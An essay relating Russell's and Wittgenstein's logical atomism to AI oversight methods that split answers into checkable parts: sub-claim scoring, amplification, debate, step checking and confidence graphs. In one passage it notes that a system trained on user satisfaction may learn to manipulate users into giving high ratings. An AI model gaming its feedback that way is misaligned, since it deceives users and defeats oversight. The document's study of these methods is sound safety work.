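# Logical atomism, its critics, and the checking of AI answers part by part

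## What logical atomism claimed

Logical atomism is a doctrine about language and reality that Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein developed in the early twentieth century. It holds that every meaningful claim can be analyzed into simple claims that cannot be broken down further, and that the truth or falsity of these simplest claims determines the truth or falsity of all the rest. Few philosophers hold it today. The objections that discredited it have become relevant again because several methods for supervising AI systems split an answer into small claims and check each one separately. Whether an objection applies to a given method depends on which part of the doctrine the method relies on.

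Russell introduced the name "logical atomism" in 1911, in a lecture to the French Philosophical Society. Logical atoms are reached by analysing what sentences mean, and are unrelated to physical atoms. His opponents were the British idealists, including F. H. Bradley. Some in that tradition held that a thing's relations to everything else are part of its nature, so considering it alone misrepresents it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism*, Russell broke with them over relations such as "taller than". Idealists wanted to reduce such a relation to properties of the two things, or to a property of the pair. But if one man is taller than another because the first is 7 feet 2 inches and the second 6 feet 6, the first height must exceed the second, which is another relation of the same kind. A property of the pair cannot settle which of A and B is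 taller, because the pair of A and B is also the pair of B and A. Russell concluded that things can stand in relations that are not part of their natures, which left him free to consider things one at a time.

### Propositions and truth-functions

A proposition is what someone asserts with a declarative sentence, and it is either true or false. A truth-function is a compound proposition whose truth or falsity depends on nothing except the truth or falsity of its parts. "And" and "or" both form truth-functions. Let p be "the kettle is on" and q "the window is open":

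| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false |

Each row is one way things might be, and the row determines the entries in the last two columns. Nobody could fill in a column for "because", since "the window is open because the kettle is on" may be true or false even when the kettle is on and the window is open.

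An elementary proposition, which Russell called "atomic", is one that cannot be analysed into simpler propositions. In the full version of logical atomism, the elementary propositions head the left-hand columns of a single truth table. If there are n of them, the table has 2ⁿ rows, each representing a complete possible state of the world. Every other claim anyone could make is a further column.

### The King of France

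The showpiece of analysis is older than the name. In 1905 Russell took up sentences such as "the present King of France is bald". France has no king, so the grammatical subject picks out nobody, and yet the sentence is plainly not gibberish. One could suppose that it is about a king who lacks existence. Russell instead denied that "the King of France" works as a name at all. Writing K for "is now King of France" and B for "is bald", he gave the sentence this structure:

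∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

In words: something is King of France, anything that is King of France is that same thing, and it is bald. The formula is equivalent to three ordinary sentences joined by "and":

- At least one person is now King of France.
- At most one person is now King of France.
- Whoever is now King of France is bald.

The claim that there is at least one such king is false, so the whole sentence is false, and we don't need a nonexistent king to explain how it can mean something. The same analysis explains why "Scott is the author of *Waverley*" can tell a reader something new. If "the author of *Waverley*" simply named Scott, the sentence would amount to "Scott is Scott". On Russell's analysis, it means that exactly one person wrote *Waverley* and that Scott is that person.

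The sentence's grammar did not show where to divide it. It has one subject and one predicate, but the analysis produced three claims, none of which has the King as its subject. The decomposition succeeds even though the claims are neither independent of one another nor elementary. If France has no king, "at most one" is automatically true, and so, by the usual convention of logic, is "whoever is King is bald", because there is no king who could make it false. Only five of the eight rows in a truth table for the three claims therefore describe a possible situation. The claims are not elementary because "king" and "France" can both be analysed further.

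Wittgenstein once believed that every proposition could be given a "complete analysis". In a 1936 remark quoted in *Logical Atomism in Russell and Wittgenstein* (Proops, 2011), he admitted that he had vaguely pictured something like Russell's definition of "the".

### Russell's atoms and Wittgenstein's

In his eight lectures *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) held that the simplest facts consist in a particular thing having a quality, such as the fact a person states by saying "This is white" while looking at a piece of chalk. Next come facts in which two things stand in a relation ("this is to the left of that"), then three, and so on. He called all of these atomic facts. "This" has to stand for what the speaker sees at that moment, not for the chalk as a physical object, because in Russell's strict sense one can name only what one is directly acquainted with. Ordinary names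 are not names in this sense. Nobody now living is acquainted with Socrates, so "Socrates" abbreviates a description such as "the philosopher who drank the hemlock", which disappears on analysis, as "the King of France" does.

Russell could therefore think of almost no names except "this" and "that", which seldom mean the same thing twice. When a listener asked how anyone could argue using such words, Russell replied that a speaker can keep using "this" for the same thing for a minute or two. He also accepted that a logically perfect language would be largely private to one speaker.

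When the lectures appeared in print, Russell wrote that he had learnt much of this from his former pupil Wittgenstein, whose views he had not been able to learn since August 1914 and who might, for all he knew, be dead. Wittgenstein's own version came out in 1921 as the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*. In it, elementary propositions consist of names in immediate combination, the names stand for objects without any complexity, and the objects combine into atomic states of affairs. The book contains no example of such an object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Logical Atomism* (2004), he later told the philosopher Norman Malcolm that he had thought of himself as a logician, and that whether a particular thing was simple was an empirical matter, not one for a logician to decide. He expected further analysis to identify the objects, but he never supplied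 a usable test for when an analysis is finished.

Wittgenstein gave no examples of simples, but he had reasons for thinking they must exist. A defined sign gets its meaning from the signs that define it, so an endless chain of definitions would never give any sign a meaning. Another argument in the *Tractatus* starts by supposing the opposite, that everything we could name is a complex whose parts might have been arranged differently. A sentence containing such a name would be true or false only if another sentence were true, the one stating that the parts are arranged in the right way. Every sentence would then lack a truth value in some possible circumstances. Wittgenstein required a meaningful sentence to have a truth value in all circumstances, and since people do say meaningful things, he concluded that some objects must exist whatever happens. That requirement is the argument's weak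 point, because vague sentences appear to have a sense without being true or false in every case, as Wittgenstein himself came to see.

### Four theses that can come apart

The doctrine bundles together at least four claims:

- Every proposition has one final analysis.
- That analysis ends in simples.
- Elementary propositions are logically independent: the truth or falsity of one leaves the truth or falsity of any other open.
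- The truth or falsity of the elementary propositions fixes that of every other proposition.

Wittgenstein held all four in the *Tractatus*. Russell held them less consistently, so an argument that refutes the *Tractatus* does not always refute him. He thought everyday sentences were too vague to have a single correct analysis, and that the job was to find a more exact replacement. He believed in simples, but when a Mr. Carr pressed him after the second lecture, he conceded that "analysis could go on forever". By 1922 he preferred the word "simpler" to "simple", reasoning that finding the constituents of a complex thing advances knowledge even if those constituents are complex too. He eventually called the question of whether analysis reaches simples unnecessary.

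Russell was close to evasive about whether atomic facts are independent of one another. In 1914 he allowed that one might perhaps follow from another, though he did not believe it, and in 1936 he made fun of Wittgenstein's view. In 1918 he did assert that each particular thing is self-subsistent, so that the universe might have consisted of one particular and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests reading this as the claim that only atomic facts about different things are independent, which is weaker than Wittgenstein's thesis. On that reading, "this is red" and "this is blue" may exclude each other, because both concern the same thing.

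Russell agreed that the truth of "p or q" needs no fact of its own beyond the facts about p and q, but he thought generalisations did need a further fact. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* he argued that a complete list of particular facts would still omit the fact that the list is complete. Wittgenstein instead treated "everything is F" as a long, possibly infinite, series of statements joined by "and".

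Atomic propositions can fix the truth of compound propositions without being independent of one another. *Logical Atomism* (Gómez and Rubenstein, 2026) describes a toy world with two objects, three alternative properties and two alternative relations. This gives fourteen atomic propositions, six about properties and eight about relations, counting an object's relation to itself. If all fourteen were independent, the world could be in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different states. If "alternative" means that each object has exactly one of the properties and each ordered pair of objects exactly one of the relations, only 3² × 2⁴, or 144, states are possible. In both cases, the fourteen truth values settle the truth of every compound built with "and", "or" and "not".

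### Decline and partial revival

The theses fell at different times and to different critics:

- 1923: Frank Ramsey, reviewing the *Tractatus*, objected to its explanation of why one point cannot have two colours at once.
- 1929: Wittgenstein gave up the independence of elementary propositions.
- 1931–32: he abandoned the conception of analysis on which the book rested.
- 1951: W. V. Quine published his case that only a body of theory, and never an isolated sentence, faces the test of experience.
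- 1953: Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* appeared, with its attack on the idea that "simple" has a single meaning.

Between the *Tractatus* and Quine, logical positivists such as Rudolf Carnap and A. J. Ayer kept atomism's method of analysis but rejected its metaphysics. In place of atomic propositions, they had "protocol sentences", which experience could directly confirm or disconfirm. Quine's view later replaced this successor to atomism.

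Some metaphysicians have since revived parts of the doctrine. Gómez and Rubenstein defend the idea that reality at bottom is logically simple, with no "and", "or", "not" or "all" in it. One of their arguments is that any choice of basic logical notions looks arbitrary, since "and" with "not" can define "or", but "or" with "not" can equally define "and". In the version they prefer, there are no conjunctive propositions. "Snow is white and grass is green" is true because it represents two atomic propositions and both obtain. They do not rely on independence, and they think the general ban on necessary connections between fundamental things is hard to maintain.

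In *Logical Combinatorialism*, Andrew Bacon (2020) defends independence by arguing that fundamental properties and relations can occur in any logically consistent arrangement. It follows that any consistent combination of atomic facts is possible. For example, if "is an electron" and "is a duplicate of" were both fundamental, a duplicate of an electron might fail to be an electron. Anyone who finds that absurd should conclude that at least one of the two has a further analysis. Bacon is describing what he calls logical possibility, however, and he stays officially neutral on whether the same freedom holds for metaphysical possibility, which philosophers argue about more often.

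*Minimal Foundations Extended Handout*, part of Bacon's current book project, adds that everything has exactly one analysis in terms of a given fundamental inventory. But the inventory need not be unique. One that contains "less massive than" instead of "more massive than" would serve equally well, just as a vector space has many possible bases. Analysis is therefore unique only relative to a chosen inventory, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the *Tractatus*.

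### Analysing a claim and checking it

Russell's analysis was meant to make claims precise, not to find out whether they are true. One of his examples was the remark that there were a number of people in the room, which nobody present would have doubted. Analysis replaces "room", "person" and "moment" with exact arrangements of the things we sense, and the result is far more doubtful than the remark. Russell expected this and did not mind it. A person checking a claim, however, wants parts that are easier to be sure of than the whole.

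Decomposition-based oversight is a procedure of this second kind. It means supervising an AI system by splitting its answer or task into parts and checking the parts separately. Some person or model must be able to judge the parts, and together they must establish the answer. The procedure does not require the simplest possible parts, or a guarantee that every claim in the language has any. Russell's three sentences about the King of France meet these requirements although they are neither elementary nor independent, so the failure of logical atomism does not by itself discredit the procedure.

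A method may still rely on one of the four theses without stating it. For example, if an answer's score is the share of its parts that are true, the score depends on the number of parts, and splitting the answer differently may change it. Under Russell's three-part analysis, "the present King of France is bald" would score two out of three, because only the claim that there is a present King of France is false.

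## How AI answers are checked part by part

People usually supervise an AI system by judging its output. This is difficult when an answer is too long for anyone to check every sentence, and may be impossible when the subject is too hard for the person judging. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called tasks of the second kind "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Waiting several years to see how the economy did would provide feedback too slowly to be of much use for training. Developers often use an easier measure instead, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

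Decomposition-based oversight splits an AI answer into parts, in the hope that someone who cannot judge the whole can still judge the parts. The parts are usually smaller claims, called sub-claims. A sub-claim that nobody splits further is a leaf, and the person or model that rules on it is the judge. The composition step is the claim that the checked parts together establish the whole answer.

Suppose that a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks an AI model what to take for a sore knee, and gets this answer:

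> Take paracetamol, not ibuprofen. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and stops platelets from working properly, so with warfarin it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol does neither, and you can take up to 4 grams a day with warfarin for as long as you need it.

Everything is sound except the end of the last sentence. Taking paracetamol regularly can strengthen warfarin's effect after some days, so a patient who keeps taking it needs extra blood tests.

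### Scoring the share of supported sub-claims

The most common method for long texts splits them into sub-claims and looks each one up. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, call this "decompose-then-verify" approach the dominant one. Its best-known version is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, tried out on AI-written biographies of 183 people. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, starting from a draft list that a language model had made. Other annotators compared each fact with the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of an answer y is

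f(y) = (supported facts in y) ÷ (all facts in y)

and a model's score is the average over the prompts that it did not decline to answer.

Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human labour cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model splits the text into facts and judges each one against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Its estimates were within two percentage points of the human scores.

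The answer about the knee begins with an instruction. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, who adapted the method to medical answers, point out that instructions are hard to check because reference works consist of statements. The other two sentences yield six sub-claims:

1. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining.
2. Ibuprofen stops platelets from working properly.
3. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.
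4. Paracetamol does not irritate the stomach lining.
5. Paracetamol does not stop platelets from working properly.
6. A patient on warfarin can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day for as long as needed.

The fourth and fifth sub-claims come from the words "Paracetamol does neither", which a judge cannot understand without seeing the sentence before them. Rewriting a sub-claim so that it can stand alone is called decontextualisation. A good medical reference supports every sub-claim except the sixth, so the answer scores five out of six, or 83%.

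Min and colleagues stated that the formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source's contents neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Medical advice violates at least the second, since the one error that could put this patient in hospital lowers the score no more than an error about the stomach lining would. The score also ignores what an answer omits, so a model can raise it by saying less.

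Later systems changed individual stages. SAFE, one of the baselines described in *ElementCheck* (2026), replaces Wikipedia with web searches for each fact. It also penalises short answers by comparing the number of supported facts with a target number (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, *TriQua*, 2026). VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) it was among the first to use the surrounding sentences when extracting them. Other changes save money. VeriFastScore extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass of a model, according to *ElementCheck*. The checker in *EAVer* (2026) groups claims by the person or thing they concern, so it would look up the paracetamol claims together, and it runs a search only if its verdict on at least one claim in the group is uncertain.

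There is still no agreed size for a sub-claim. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of an indivisible claim from Russell, but most developers set the size with worked examples in a prompt. On the same test material, Magomere and colleagues got an average of 22.9 sub-claims with FActScore's prompt, 8.1 with their own trained splitter and 1.7 with a rival one. They want sub-claims to suit the judge in size, be verifiable, follow from the original sentence, together cover everything verifiable in it, and make sense alone.

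Splitting an answer into sub-claims often produces invalid ones. Huang and colleagues examined a small sample of three medical answers by hand and found that only 14 of the 75 sub-claims from FActScore's prompt were valid, compared with 28 of 39 from their own prompt. In one error, the splitter extracted the claim that the tests are rare from a sentence that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon".

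A sub-claim can also be too large. The sixth sub-claim about the knee includes a dose and a duration, and only the duration is wrong. Liu and colleagues would split it into a core statement (a patient on warfarin can take paracetamol) and two qualifiers, and count one of the three units as wrong. In their tests on the FActScore biographies, this scoring had a smaller average error against human scores than either of two rival systems, with all five language models they tried.

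The rule for combining the results also varies. FActScore reports a proportion, but Magomere and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if all its sub-claims are, so the last sentence about the knee fails. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the models it released in August, reports both kinds of figure. A grading model with web access looks for factual errors, and OpenAI gives the share of claims that contain one and the share of responses that contain at least one, including on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. These two shares can differ widely. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors fall at random, about 26% of answers with thirty claims will contain an error.

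### Answering through sub-questions

Looking claims up works only if some source already contains the answer. Factored cognition is meant for questions that nobody has answered yet. The research organisation Ought, in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, defines it as breaking a sophisticated task into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Iterated amplification, the proposal of Christiano and colleagues, turns this into a way of training a model:

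1. A person receives a question and writes a sub-question that would help to answer it. A copy of the model answers. The person reads the reply, writes another sub-question, and after a fixed number of these gives a final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing sub-questions and in combining the replies.
3. The imitator, with copies of the main model to help it, answers a large number of questions.
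4. The main model learns to give those answers directly, without the sub-questions.

Then the cycle repeats with better copies of the model. At first the model's replies are useless, and it learns only from questions the person can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and so on.

For the patient on warfarin, the top question might be whether the answer is safe to follow. The person checking it could ask whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin, whether paracetamol does, whether the length of treatment matters, and what other medicines the patient takes. The reply about length of treatment would reveal the error. Splitting the answer's text could not have raised the question about other medicines, because the answer never mentioned them.

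Combining the replies takes judgement, because there is no formula for it. For example, to choose between two designs for a public transport system, Christiano and colleagues split the question into usefulness, cost and possible risks, and say that weighing these takes value judgements. The model is supposed to learn those judgements along with the skill. The split doesn't have to be efficient or the only one possible. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone, even if only slightly.

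A sub-question can also depend on the answer to an earlier one. One of the paper's test tasks was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied many times. To find its position after 2k shuffles, one finds its position after k shuffles and then finds where k more shuffles move it from there, so the second sub-question cannot be written until the first is answered.

That task was one of five artificial ones, and a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person. Amplification learned all five almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This shows that the training loop can be stable but, as Christiano and colleagues say, it doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

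### Debating one branch of the argument

Amplification has to answer every sub-question that the person asks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in the same year, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A debate examines a single line of argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares the two, describing factored cognition as a person working through manageable subtasks and debate as eventually focusing on one claim that is easy to verify.

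Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter.

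The method is recursive because a debater can defend a large claim by dividing it. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million, which is more than the judge can count. The debater must also state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and the judge can check that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The opponent says which, the first debater divides that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add the figures in each round and check whether that last number is prime.

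In the medical case, one system defends the answer as it stands and the other proposes paracetamol for a few days only, with a blood test if the pain lasts. The second system doesn't need to mention platelets or stomach linings. It attacks the words "for as long as you need it" and quotes a passage from the drug's prescribing information. If the first system has no reply, the judge decides the whole debate on that passage. Irving and colleagues add that the evidence debaters reveal must be impossible to fake, since a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin.

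So the judge rules on one leaf, and nobody checks the others. The verdict on the whole answer depends on an inference about the players. A strong opponent would have attacked the weakest point, so if the answer survives there, it would probably have survived elsewhere. The inference fails if the opponent cannot find the weak point. Computing power is also a problem, because the 2018 argument requires the honest side to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced new rules that reduce this requirement.

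The only experiment in the 2018 paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When two competing programs chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. A pixel is an unusually convenient leaf, since it cannot be ambiguous and the programs could not lie about it.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In step checking, a person or another model judges each step of that reasoning in order and accepts the conclusion if every step is sound. Ought contrasts "process-based" systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps directly, with "outcome-based" ones, in which they supervise only the final result.

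The reasoning behind the advice about the knee might run as follows:

1. The patient takes warfarin, which slows clotting.
2. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and stops platelets from working properly.
3. So ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.
4. Paracetamol has neither of those effects.
5. So the patient can take paracetamol with warfarin for as long as needed.

The fifth step does not follow, because the first four do not rule out that a drug could be dangerous in a third way, such as by strengthening the warfarin. A judge can see this without looking anything up or knowing whether the conclusion is true. FActScore would find the same mistake only by comparing the conclusion with a source. Its list of sub-claims also drops the word "so", which marks the inference that step checking examines.

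Step checking is therefore the least atomistic of these methods. The judge reads each step alongside the earlier ones and checks whether it is right given them. Small chances of error still accumulate. If each of twenty steps has a 98% chance of being right given that all the earlier ones are, the whole chain has a 67% chance of being right.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) explains its logic more fully than any of these proposals. It deals with AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. King and colleagues want to estimate the probability that an agent succeeded, using only the written record of what it did.

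A language model starts from the claim that the agent accomplished its task and splits it into sub-claims. For a coding agent that had to repair a faulty function, these might be that the reported bug is gone and that no new defects have appeared. Each sub-claim must be necessary for the claim above it, and together they must be sufficient, so that

G ≡ G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₘ

When a claim is split into sub-claims, it must be true exactly when all of them are, and they must be mutually independent given the record. A second kind of move restates a general claim in terms of the particular task without changing when it is true. The model then attaches evidence from the record to each leaf, a claim that is not broken down further. A separate call to a model gives each leaf a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the estimate for the whole claim.

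Two of the four theses of the *Tractatus* reappear here almost unchanged: the truth of the parts determines the truth of the whole, and the parts are independent of one another. The other two are missing, because King and colleagues do not assume that a claim has only one correct split, and they stop splitting when a judge can assess a leaf directly, whether or not it is simple in any deeper sense.

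If every split is exact, the top claim is equivalent to all the leaves joined by "and", even if the leaves overlap. The independence thesis is needed only for multiplying their probabilities. If the six sub-claims about the knee each had a probability of 95%, multiplying would give 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Without independence, the probability that all six are true could be anywhere from 70%, if no two can be false together, to 95%, if they are always all true or all false. Judging each leaf on the supposition that the earlier ones are true, as a step checker does, also avoids assuming independence. King and colleagues decided against this because it makes the questions more complex and may make the result depend on the order of the leaves.

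Actual graphs only partly meet the specification. The researchers sampled 300 graphs and had three language models test the logical links. In graphs that GPT-5.6 Sol built for software tasks, the sub-claims were sufficient for the claim above them in 92% to 99% of checks, depending on the judge, but the restatements kept their meaning in only 41% to 75%. In graphs by the smaller model Qwen-3.8 27B, the sub-claims were sufficient in 67% to 82% of checks, and the restatements kept their meaning in 29% to 54%.

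The estimates were still useful. When a model simply stated its confidence that the agent had succeeded, the figure missed the actual success rate by an average of 18 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With the graphs, the average gap was 9 to 24 points. Qwen's graphs gave better estimates than GPT-5.6 Sol's on all three sets of tasks, even though all three judges rated GPT-5.6 Sol's splits as more faithful to the specification, so the accuracy of the splits apparently doesn't explain Qwen's advantage.

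Much of the gain came from multiplying. Models tend to be overconfident, and multiplying numbers below one lowers the estimate. On one set of office tasks, averaging the leaf probabilities left a gap of 51 points, while multiplying them left 13. Multiplying doesn't explain all of the gain, because the graphs kept a smaller lead after the researchers corrected every method for overconfidence. But the graphs were not consistently better at telling successes from failures, and on the software tasks Qwen did this better by simply stating its confidence. Multiplying can also make the estimate too low. On the office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs gave an average confidence of 15%, but the agents succeeded 39% of the time. Counting the same doubt in several overlapping leaves would lower the estimate in this way, though King and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

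### What each method assumes

An objection to logical atomism applies to a checking method only if the method relies on the assumption that the objection refutes. For example, in 1929 Wittgenstein gave up the view that elementary propositions are logically independent. The product rule needs independence, but step checking does not. The independence it needs is probabilistic rather than logical, but if one leaf entails or excludes another, the two cannot be probabilistically independent given the record unless the record already settles one of them.

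| Assumption | Share of supported sub-claims | Iterated amplification | Debate (2018) | Step checking | Confidence Reasoning Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence: the truth of one part leaves the others open | Partly: overlapping sub-claims count twice | No: one sub-question may build on another | No | No: the judge takes earlier steps as given | Yes, but only for multiplying |
| Correct split: there is a right way to divide the answer | Yes: a different split changes the score | No: any split that helps will do | No: any split that exposes the error will do | Partly: a step must not be so large that it hides a gap | Partly: several splits may do, but each must be exact |
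| Stable meaning: a part means the same alone as in the answer | Yes, after decontextualisation | Yes: each copy answers its sub-question separately | Partly: the judge reads the whole exchange | No: the judge reads each step in place | Partly: the judge also sees the task and a shortened record |
| Separate testing: evidence can settle one part at a time | Yes | Mostly: the person can compare replies | Yes, for the final disputed claim | Partly: only with the earlier steps assumed | Yes |
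| Verifiability: evidence could show each part to be true or false | Yes | No: some parts are value judgements | Partly: the judge must be able to decide the final claim | Partly: the judge must be able to tell whether a step follows | Partly: a leaf without evidence still gets a probability |
| Sound composition step: the checked parts establish the whole | Only if a reader takes the score as a verdict on the answer | Yes: the person must combine the replies well | Yes: a false answer must contain a false part that the opponent can find | Yes: sound steps must add up to a sound conclusion | Yes: the leaves together must equal the top claim |

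## Whether the parts must be independent

The independence of elementary propositions was the first of the four theses Wittgenstein gave up. The best-known objection to it is the colour-exclusion problem.

### Two colours at one point

Take a single point in someone's field of vision at a single moment, and two exact shades, one red and one blue. The argument then runs:

1. "This point is red" and "this point is blue" cannot both be true.
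2. The *Tractatus* recognises no necessity except logical necessity, so asserting both must be a logical contradiction.
3. Two elementary propositions cannot contradict each other, because they are independent.
4. So the two statements cannot both be elementary, and a full analysis would bring the contradiction to light.
5. But neither statement seems to have an analysis. Giving a point one exact shade is about as simple as a statement can get.

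If step 5 is right, Wittgenstein has to give up either the premise about necessity or the independence of elementary propositions.

Wittgenstein knew about the problem when he wrote the Tractatus. In remark 6.3751 he accepted that colour statements are not elementary, and held that the "logical structure of colour" rules out two colours in one place at once. He added a case from physics, where a particle cannot have two velocities at once. This means that it cannot be in two places at once, which means that particles in different places at the same time are different particles.

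Frank Ramsey replied in his 1923 review that this only moves the difficulty. Even if physicists can translate "red" and "blue" into statements about moving particles, it is still impossible for one particle to be in two places at once, and that looks like a necessary truth about space, time and matter rather than a truth of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein had already seen this. In a notebook entry of August 1916, he wrote only that the impossibility about particles looks *more* like a logical one than the impossibility about colours does. He expected further analysis to show that it was a logical impossibility.

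### Degrees of brightness

Young (2004), in *Wittgenstein’s Tractatus Project as Philosophy of Information*, describes one repair and explains why it falls short. The repair takes "red" to mean "contains some red", and treats "green" and "blue" the same way. These three claims are independent, since a colour may contain any mixture. "Purely red" then means "red, not green and not blue", and "purely blue" means "blue, not red and not green", so the two contradict each other in the ordinary way. But an exact shade can only be specified by giving the amount of red in it, and having six degrees of red excludes having five.

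Wittgenstein, in *Some Remarks on Logical Form* (1929), took up statements of degree. He had once thought that they resembled a list of what is in someone's pocket: a penny, a shilling, two keys and nothing else. On that model, "this has two units of brightness" would break down into one statement for each unit. Let E(b) mean that a thing E has one unit of brightness. There are two ways to write down the claim that it has two:

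- E(b) ∧ E(b). This repeats one statement, and so it means only that E has one unit.
- E(b′) ∧ E(b″), with a separate name for each unit. If something has just one unit of brightness, one could then ask whether it is b′ or b″. The question is absurd, because units of brightness are not separate objects like coins.

Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree cannot be analysed further. Numbers must therefore occur inside elementary propositions, and some elementary propositions exclude others. He observed that everyday speech already treats one value as ruling out another. If someone has told you that it is eighty degrees outside and you ask whether it is also ninety, they will reply, "I told you it was eighty".

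He was careful to write "exclude" and not "contradict". A contradiction has a truth table in which every row comes out false, including the row where both parts are true. For "this point is red and this point is blue" he thought that there was no such row to fill in:

| This point is red | This point is blue |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| false | false |

Wittgenstein compared a coloured point to a chair with room for only one person. "Brown now sits in this chair" and "Jones now sits in this chair" cannot both be true, so their truth table lacks the row in which both are. The truth table for Russell's three claims about the King of France also lacks rows, but Russell could use his analysis to explain why. Wittgenstein could only say that a perfect notation would have a rule excluding the missing row, and that nobody could state such rules until the analysis of colour was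 complete.

### The ruler

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein had compared a proposition to a ruler laid against reality. On 25 December 1929, at the Vienna home of the philosopher Moritz Schlick, he said that he would now compare the ruler to a whole system of propositions (quoted in Andrew Lugg, *Wittgenstein on Colour, 1916–1950*, 2025). Someone who measures a table lays all the ruler's marks against it at once, and a reading of 80 centimetres also rules out 79 and 81. In the same way, someone who finds that a point is blue also knows that it is not red, green or yellow.

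This explains why a point cannot have two colours, with no need to search for a hidden contradiction. It also changes the unit of information, because a person who looks learns where something is on a scale, and that one position implies many true statements about the other positions. Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Remarks*, which he compiled in 1930, that the concept of an elementary proposition had lost all of its earlier significance.

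### Attempts to restore independence

Several philosophers think that Wittgenstein gave up too soon. Young's solution uses the way computers store colours. In one 8-bit system, two bits record the amount of blue, three the amount of green and three the amount of red, which allows 2⁸ = 256 colours. A yellowish green, for example, is 01111011. Young takes the elementary propositions to be statements such as "the third bit is on at this point", each of which can be true or false regardless of the others. Any two colours differ in at least one bit, so giving a point both colours means asserting that some bit is both on and off, which is the kind of contradiction that Wittgenstein promised in the *Tractatus*. The solution also works for degrees, since five is 101 in binary and six is 110, and these differ in the last two bits.

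Young raises an objection to his own proposal. If people can tell 257 colours apart, the code needs a ninth bit, and nine independent bits allow 512 combinations, 255 of which stand for no colour that anyone can distinguish. But if these combinations are impossible, the bits are not independent. He answers that the later Wittgenstein let the rules of language decide how many colour terms there are. Those rules could permit 512 terms, even if people only apply 257 of them.

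A scheme called the dividing notation gets the same result without a computer's palette. Yellow, green, blue and red are at the corners of a square, counterclockwise from the bottom left, and every mixture has a place inside. The first two questions are whether a shade lies in the right half of the square and whether it lies in the upper half. The next two are the same questions about the quarter that contains it. For pure red the answers are no, yes, no, yes, and for pure blue they are all yes, so the two contradict each other on the first and third questions. Every combination of answers picks out one of sixteen small squares, so the answers are independent. More questions give finer shades, and the method extends to any quality that varies along a finite number of dimensions. Sarah Moss proposed another solution in *Solving the Color Incompatibility Problem* (2012).

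If these repairs work, colour exclusion does not refute the independence thesis. But they are little use to someone checking an answer, because the independent parts are harder to judge than the whole. Anyone with normal sight can tell that a ball is red. To judge whether the third bit of its colour code is on, the same person would first have to identify the colour and then look up the code, so the supposedly simpler claim depends on the judgement it was meant to replace.

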